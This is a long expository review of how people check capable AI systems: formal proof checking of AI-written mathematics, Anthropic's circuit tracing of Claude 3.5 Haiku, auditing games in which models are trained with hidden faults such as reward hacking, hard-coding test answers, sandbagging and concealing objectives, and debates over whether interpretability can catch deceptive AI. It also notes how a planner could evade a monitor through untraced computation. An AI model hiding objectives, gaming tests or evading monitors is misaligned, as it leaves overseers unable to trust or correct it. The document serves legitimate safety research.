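The Kepler project needed 20 years of human work because people wrote the formal proof. AI models can now write such proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented solutions to ten open problems, and the model that found the solutions also translated each argument into Lean, another proof assistant. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of an unproved step. According to Quartz (2026), the ten proofs contained no such gaps.

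On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had produced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

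This time, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two were also affected. OpenAI revised another 14. OpenAI credits its own audit with discovering the problem, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

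These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have reviewed the whole collection so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. For those, mathematicians are in the same position as the Kepler referees, but with hundreds of results to check instead of one. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that specialised research proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

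Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, though another mathematician, Hector Pasten, thought the ones he had looked at were better than others at citing earlier work. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. With a Lean proof, he could check whether the result was true, but he would not necessarily understand why.

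### Proving the wrong statement

Proof checking is the clearest case so far of a simple system reliably checking a far more capable one. The kernel could never have found the proofs it checks, but it stays just as reliable when the prover becomes more intelligent. However, it guarantees only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, so a person still has to decide whether that is the theorem they wanted to prove.

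The formal version of the Kepler conjecture shows how easily this could go wrong. It treats each ball as having a radius of 1, and counts the balls whose centres lie inside a large sphere of radius *r*. In words, it reads:

> For every packing, there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the count is at most π*r*³/√18 + *c**r*².

The large sphere has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by *r*³ gives the share of the sphere that the balls fill, apart from a small error at the edge. This share is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As *r* grows, the bound approaches π/√18, or about 0.74, as Kepler claimed.

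Suppose the author changes the order and writes "for every *r* of at least 1, there is a number *c*". The sentence looks almost the same, but it is now worthless, because whatever the count is for a particular *r*, a large enough *c* makes the inequality true. The statement would hold even if balls could fill 90 per cent of space. A proof assistant would still accept a proof of it, because the proof would be valid.

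People can guard against this by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which are much shorter than the proof. Hales and colleagues list further checks, including whether anyone has added an axiom and whether the proof assistant displays its formulas correctly. They cite advice that an auditor should assume malicious intent, since someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the system. The same advice would apply to an AI model that writes both the proof and the formal statement. Some of OpenAI's revisions corrected statements and hypotheses as well as proofs, and a checker cannot test whether a statement expresses what its author meant.

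Outside mathematics, a formal guarantee is available for some questions people might put to a tool AI, such as Karnofsky's example of planning a route. Along with its route, the planner could give every junction a number, starting with 0 at the starting point. A checker would confirm that the number never rises along any road by more than the road's length, and that the number at the destination equals the length of the proposed route. No route on the map can then be shorter, because the lengths of its roads must add up to at least the number at the destination. The checker looks at each road once and does not need any record of the planner's search.

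This proves that the route is the shortest on the map, but not that the map is accurate or that the driver would enjoy the road. Armstrong's request to prevent human suffering has no equivalent of the map. Somebody would have to write a formal definition of suffering and a formal model of how the world responds to a plan. A proof would hold only for that definition and model and would not cover anything they omitted, which was Armstrong's worry about objective definitions. Without such a definition, the case for a plan remains an argument in ordinary language, where people can miss a flawed step and there is no kernel to reject it.

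## Tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

MYCIN's rules and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture were written in languages that people had designed, but a trained neural network has no such language. Its behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output, without anyone deciding what each one should mean.

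A large language model is a network of this kind. It continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the information at each position with many small units called neurons. A developer can record the activity of every neuron, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the record useless for following the model's reasoning.

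People can read all the numbers inside a language model without being able to follow the steps of its computation. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the first is active for one concept, the second for another, and both for the third. Someone who sees only that the first neuron is active can't tell whether the first or the third concept is present. A language model spreads far more concepts over far more neurons.

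*Interpretability* is the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and do. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on tracing a model's computation from prompt to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

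### Building a readable replacement

The method describes the model in terms of features instead of neurons. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. The procedure has seven steps.

1. The researchers train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are the features. Each one reads the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
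2. They give the original model a prompt and note which features are active. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.
3. They fit the replacement to this prompt. It copies the original's attention patterns, and *error nodes* supply whatever the features failed to reproduce.
4. They draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Its arrows show how strongly each node acts on later ones.
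5. They prune the graph by removing nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group those that play the same part on this prompt.
7. They alter a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Training the transcoder balances accurate imitation against using few features. It minimizes the squared distance between each MLP's output *y* and the transcoder's imitation *ŷ*, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. The transcoder could otherwise imitate the model with patterns as tangled as the original ones. The penalty keeps all but a few features inactive at a time, and many of the features match something a person can name.

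The arrows are easy to calculate because the attention patterns are fixed. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has strength *a*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>st</sub>, where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activity of *s* and *w*<sub>st</sub> is the weight of the connection. Suppose three features with activities of 2, 1 and 4 connect to a fourth with weights of 0.5, 3 and −0.25. They contribute 1, 3 and −1, and the fourth feature is active if the total, 3, exceeds its threshold.

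Pruning also has to allow for indirect routes. The researchers put the sizes of the arrows in a matrix *A*, scaled so that the arrows entering each node add up to 1. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … then gives each node's influence on every other node over routes of every length. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows before pruning. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how complete the graph remains as it shrinks. Completeness here is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features and tokens account for.

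| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can survey 27 nodes without much trouble, but by then more than 40 per cent of the account is missing.

Once the researchers add the error nodes, the replacement always gives the same output as the original, because the error nodes correct every discrepancy. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the replacement works in the same way. That evidence has to come from altering the original model.

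### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly continues with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. Haiku might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

The researchers examined the text in which each feature was active and the tokens it made more likely. Four features responded most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others responded to the idea more generally, including in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The researchers grouped both kinds as "capital", and grouped several features for different Texan subjects as "Texas". They called another group "say Austin" because its features raised the probability of the token "Austin". One of these was most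 active on text about landmarks in central Texas, so its label was based on its effect on the output.

The simplified graph contains these routes:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from those for "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate a group called "say a capital", which favours the names of capitals in general.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin".
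- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

According to the graph, Haiku both reasons in two steps and takes a shortcut. To test this, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Before any change, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. When the "Dallas" features were inhibited, activity in the "Texas" features fell, and the leading continuations became "Albany", at 34 per cent, and "Sacramento", at 33 per cent. These are still state capitals, but of the wrong states. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features had the opposite effect and produced continuations that were not capitals.

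The researchers then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated features from prompts about other places. The prompt itself still mentioned Dallas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the new features | Likeliest continuation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
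| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are strong evidence that the original model, and not just its replacement, represents the place in an intermediate step, because it is hard to see how a memorised sentence about Dallas could produce "Constantinople". Places that are not American states needed a much stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues think may mean that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit.

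Some successful tests are weaker evidence than others. The technique holds the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on other features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they alter whole groups of features at once. The experiments confirm the graph's overall structure but leave most of its individual arrows untested.

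### A rhyme chosen before the line began

The researchers had a good idea of what they would find in the Dallas prompt, but a rhyming couplet surprised them. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line and then pick a last word that rhymed and made sense.

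When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the next line ended in the chosen word.

In this small case, people read a plan inside a model before it appeared in the output, as a monitor would need to do with an AI agent about to act. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The graph looks the same either way, so a monitor who finds no sign of a plan can't conclude there is none.

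### Two accounts of 36 + 59

A doctor could ask MYCIN HOW it had reached a conclusion, and Lindsey and colleagues similarly asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer, 95, was correct, and its explanation described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The graph contained a different method, with no step that corresponds to carrying the 1. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, ending with a feature for sums near 92. In parallel, another set handled only the last digits. It included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

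Experiments that altered the model supported most of this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which is still about the right size and ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. They advise readers to treat such neat patterns with caution.

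Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever the method. Haiku's explanation would pass most people's checks because the arithmetic is sound and the answer is right, but it doesn't describe the computation shown in the graph. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is a better candidate for monitoring, although Lindsey and colleagues found mismatches there too.

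Addition was also unusually easy to study. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot how each feature responded to every pair. The plots revealed mistakes in labels they had based only on passages of text. For example, they had labelled the feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every situation in which a model might deceive someone, so mistakes in labelling a feature for deception would be much harder to find.

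The same feature was also active in contexts its label doesn't suggest. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication. The journal's numbering implies a starting point of 1959, so volume 36 corresponds to 1995 (1959 + 36). The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, which the researchers learned only by looking at a wide range of text.

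### How much of the model the graphs miss

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement works without its error nodes. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. They excluded tokens that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which it predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

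The reported error in reproducing Haiku's MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the small model, whose transcoder had only a third as many features. Enlarging Haiku's transcoder reduced the error. Still, the more capable model was harder to imitate even with a larger replacement, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the method to much stronger systems.

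Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They were trying to explain ordinary behaviour, not to separate known bad cases from good ones, so their estimate doesn't imply that a monitor using the graphs would miss 75 per cent of bad cases. Testing whether interpretability tools can find a fault that nobody has pointed out needs a different kind of experiment.

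The graphs also miss more of the computation on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They think this happened because the prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training text. Attackers often write in strange ways on purpose, so the method is likely to be weakest on the prompts that a monitor most needs to understand.

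The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so its graphs can leave out important steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to a feature marking the text after "(B)" as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns.

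The graphs also include only active features, and sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents a fact about somebody, it may be because these features were inactive when they should have been active. A researcher who already suspects this can add them to the graph, but one who doesn't would have to search through millions of inactive features.

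These gaps matter more if a system is selecting for what its monitor can't see. Neither paper suggests that Haiku does this. But the planner in Armstrong's argument could escape detection without falsifying a graph if the incriminating part of its computation lay in the attention patterns or the error nodes.

### One graph for each token

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours.

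Each graph explains the choice of one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, or 1,000 to 2,000 hours of annotation, roughly six months to a year of full-time work. A monitor could skip the many uninteresting tokens, but would first need a way to tell which ones matter. Haiku writes an answer of that length in seconds, so people fall far behind even if the effort grows only in proportion, as the reply to Armstrong supposed.

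Anthropic released tracing software for other researchers, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. More people can now share the work of reading the graphs, but each graph still takes as long to read.

### Language models that read the graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically and found that no method could replace human judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the labelling. They used the ordinary neurons of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because earlier work had found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of features. If that holds generally, the mixed responses of single neurons are less of an obstacle than Anthropic's researchers assumed.

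For each neuron, ADAG calculates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, but the researchers choose how many groups there are. One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's calculated contributions from each description alone. ADAG keeps the descriptions that produce the best predictions.

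Arora and colleagues compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups of neurons from questions like the one about Dallas. Both kinds of description predicted what activated a group about equally well, with average correlations of about 0.78 and 0.77 between the predicted and true values. The automatic descriptions were better at predicting a group's effect on the output, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that had led Llama to give harmful medical advice.

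Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into named groups. The graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. Sorting a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, so 1,000 of them would cost around $50. People would need 1,000 hours or more to sort that many.

They tested the method on 100 questions that required an intermediate step such as Texas. It found a group for that step in 97 graphs. In two others, the relevant features were present but GPT-5 mini failed to group them, and in the last, they were absent from the pruned graph. The method therefore missed 2 of the 99 cases in which the graph contained the relevant features. Because every question required an intermediate step, the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

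Patel and colleagues also looked for surprises. They produced graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a stronger OpenAI model rate them, and read the ten it rated most promising. Two of the ten were interesting, and nobody knows how many of the other 990 were. In one of the two, Gemma was given a sentence about a highway following "the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let Gemma continue, it named a river.

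These results make the effort of tracing look like a much less serious problem than it did in 2025, but there are two reservations. The first is that, on arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that people had already found. A label like "numbers" may be accurate but fail to distinguish carrying a 1 from combining two estimates. People who read the labels instead of the features are again relying on a summary, as Armstrong expected.

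Both experiments also used readers that were more capable than the models they were reading. GPT-5 mini is far stronger than Gemma-2-2B, and ADAG used recent Claude models to describe and summarise parts of Llama. But a chain of overseers needs a weaker system to read the graph of a stronger one. A weaker reader might manage this, because labelling a feature from examples may be easier than doing the task the model uses it for, but neither experiment tested this.

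### Networks trained with fewer connections

Anthropic's method takes a finished model and looks for a readable version of it. The alternative is to train a readable model from the start, which is closer to what the reader who answered Armstrong had in mind. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports an attempt to do this by forcing most of a language model's weights to zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each neuron interacts with only a few others.

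The researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or part of a network, that could still perform a given simple task. In the sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that were about equally good at predicting text. The circuits were also necessary, since removing one severely damaged performance on the task even though almost all of the network was left intact.

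*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights, the smallest parts of a network. It found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. This is the nearest equivalent so far to reading MYCIN's rules one at a time. But a weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, just as the effect of a MYCIN rule depended on the other rules.

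Sparsity makes models less capable, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes sparse models as retaining only some of their ability to model language. The comparison of circuit sizes doesn't contradict this, because each sparse model was paired with a dense one that was no better at predicting text. A company that wanted the strongest possible model for its money would still choose a dense one. The evidence also comes from small models and simple behaviours, whereas Haiku was already in commercial use when Anthropic traced it.

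OpenAI's researchers have tried to get around the inefficiency of sparse models by linking one to an existing dense model. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. Training continues until a mixture of sparse and dense layers can still predict text well. The dense model could then stay in use while people studied the sparse one. But they would again be studying a replacement, and would have to alter the dense model to find out whether it worked in the same way.

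## Audits of models with a planted fault

The reader who answered Armstrong expected people to debug a transparent system as well as follow its reasoning. Davis demonstrated debugging on MYCIN, but the doctor in his session already knew that the diagnosis was wrong. Anthropic's graphs of Haiku also start from a prompt that a researcher has chosen. Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out is much harder, because the auditor doesn't know which prompts would reveal it.

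Researchers test this with *auditing games*. One group trains a fault into a model, and another tries to identify it. Because the first group knows the answer, the researchers can count how often the auditors fail, which is impossible in an audit of an ordinary model.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed such games as a way to validate audits. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing what its developers want, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

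Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. People cannot play again once they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI auditor as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that could question the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won the game in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to stick to its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

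Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Searching the training data can uncover a fault described there, but an auditor who finds the fault that way has not read the model's internals.

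Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One reader of the announcement worried that the missed behaviours included two of the most dangerous: doing deliberately poor research and writing code only to pass its tests.

### Fourteen faults in 56 models

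Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, because testing a tool on a single model cannot show whether it works in general. Some faults, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally.

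The researchers planted each fault in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the faulty behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed their fault when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used rewritten versions of these answers that did not reveal the fault. The stronger method also penalised the original answers. Combining 14 faults with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

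The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model but a more capable one than Llama 3.3. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the planted fault.

Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as an assistant's answers. Two similar tools made the target write what a user might say next (53.2 per cent) or begin its answer with particular words (51.6 per cent).

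Five tools did use the internals. A *sparse autoencoder*, a close relative of the transcoder that Anthropic used to trace Haiku, breaks the model's internal activity down into features. An activation oracle is a language model that describes this activity in words. A third tool reads off the next token that a middle layer already favours. The remaining two add a pattern to the activity to push the model towards honesty or confession. Sheshadri and colleagues report how the average of these five tools compared with ordinary conversation on each kind of model:

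| How the fault got in | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Milder | +0.9 points (from 33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. One tool, the push towards honesty, lowered the average by reducing the success rate to 22.3 per cent. In the same figures, the other four tools averaged about 39 per cent, slightly better than conversation alone.

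This result is much less favourable to interpretability than the one Anthropic had reported seven months earlier. The training method may be part of the explanation, since internal tools helped most on AuditBench's document-trained models, which were inspired by the game that Marks and colleagues designed. The auditors in AuditBench also had no training data to search.

### When the auditor had the clue and missed the fault

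Interpretability sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version that was trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, the auditor found this fault in 1 of 16 investigations using conversation alone. When the sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, the auditor asked about AI policy, and it found the fault in 8 of 16. It found the fault in 14 with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that need no internal access. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The tool that made the model write a user's messages exposed that fault in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

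In other cases the auditor had the clue but did not use it. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which points almost directly at the fault, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When summaries of another model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which was the planted fault, the auditor interpreted this as sycophancy.

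Some tools also produced false leads. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those faults.

TEIRESIAS avoided this problem because MYCIN's rules connected each conclusion to its conditions. A list of active features has no such connections, so the auditor has to invent a hypothesis that explains the features, which is hard, and then test it, which is fairly easy. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of the tools. But the auditor was already stronger than the models it examined, as with the automatic reading of graphs.

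### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A company that already knows what problem it is looking for can use a model's internals with less effort, by collecting examples with and without the problem and training a *linear probe* to separate them. The probe calculates *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity, and flags the case when the result exceeds a threshold. Training only has to choose the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so nobody needs to know what any individual number in *x* means.

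In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

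The linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than a detector built from a few meaningful features. It scored above 0.999 on those prompts, where the score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. The best single feature could not separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the feature-based detector to cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

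The autoencoder itself seems to lose some relevant information. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the model's activity. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and worked on the study, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a big convert to probes, which he described as a boring technique that works.

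The comparison counts less against sparse autoencoders when the goal is debugging, because a probe needs labelled examples of the fault and the auditor in an auditing game has none. Sparse autoencoders can draw attention to something that nobody has thought to label, and they did so in this study. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe as well. This advantage may not be unique to sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, also used them to find misleading patterns and poor data, but obtained similar results with simpler methods.

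### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Many researchers value interpretability because an AI that wants to deceive people can say whatever they hope to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an optimistic case for looking inside models. He suggested, for example, that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time.

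In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer believes this argument. He agrees that behaviour is an unreliable guide to a deceptive system, but he thinks people who stress this hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors even when the model does nothing to confuse them, and researchers have no independent list of a model's true features to check their findings against.

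The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Auditors who find a circuit for deception can test it by altering the model, but if they find none, they have to show that they didn't miss one. It is unclear whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model would be enough. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is pessimistic that any method can reach that level if the system is far more intelligent than people.

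One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. A further objection was that even the understood part might be unsafe, because a feature can mean something slightly different from its label and the feature's exact strength can carry extra information.

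Nanda's forecast is about what people will achieve without an enormous amount of AI assistance, and he explicitly makes an exception for a future in which vast numbers of AI researchers work on the problem. He also doubts probes, and said in the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that he would be shocked if they gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Smith and colleagues' near-perfect score is consistent with this, since they gave all their unfamiliar prompts to the same well-studied model.

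### What a second imperfect check is worth

Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. He calls it "a valuable source of de-correlated signal", meaning its errors may differ from those of the other checks.

The value of a second check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose one check misses 42 per cent of faulty models, roughly the miss rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and another misses 61 per cent, roughly the miss rate of the four better internal tools. If the misses are independent, both checks fail on 0.42 × 0.61, or about 26 per cent, of the faulty models. But if the second check catches only models that the first also catches, 42 per cent are still missed. The second check also adds false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 5 per cent of sound models would together flag almost 10 per cent.

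AuditBench gives some reason to expect overlap, because the internal tools helped most on the models that were already easiest to audit. But it did not test the combination, since the auditor received only one extra tool at a time. Some faults are also hard to find by questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its ability. Auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the sandbagging models.

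A commenter on Nanda's essay gave another reason why such experiments might undervalue interpretability. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into training a test model to hide a fault. Questioning may therefore work less well on commercial models than on test models, while the internals may remain informative. Nanda agreed in principle, though he hoped some behavioural tests would still work despite such training.

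### Repairing faults without locating them

In Davis's demonstration, the doctor found the missing rule and typed it in. Developers can often repair a neural network without diagnosing the fault, by retraining the network until it behaves better.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. For each of ten known faults, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and all the agents could see the scores before trying again.

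For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

If a method raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, it has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so they could not succeed by improving only one. With two benchmarks, closing 90 per cent of the gap on one and 40 per cent on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 per cent, but closing 90 per cent on one and none on the other gives zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

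| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

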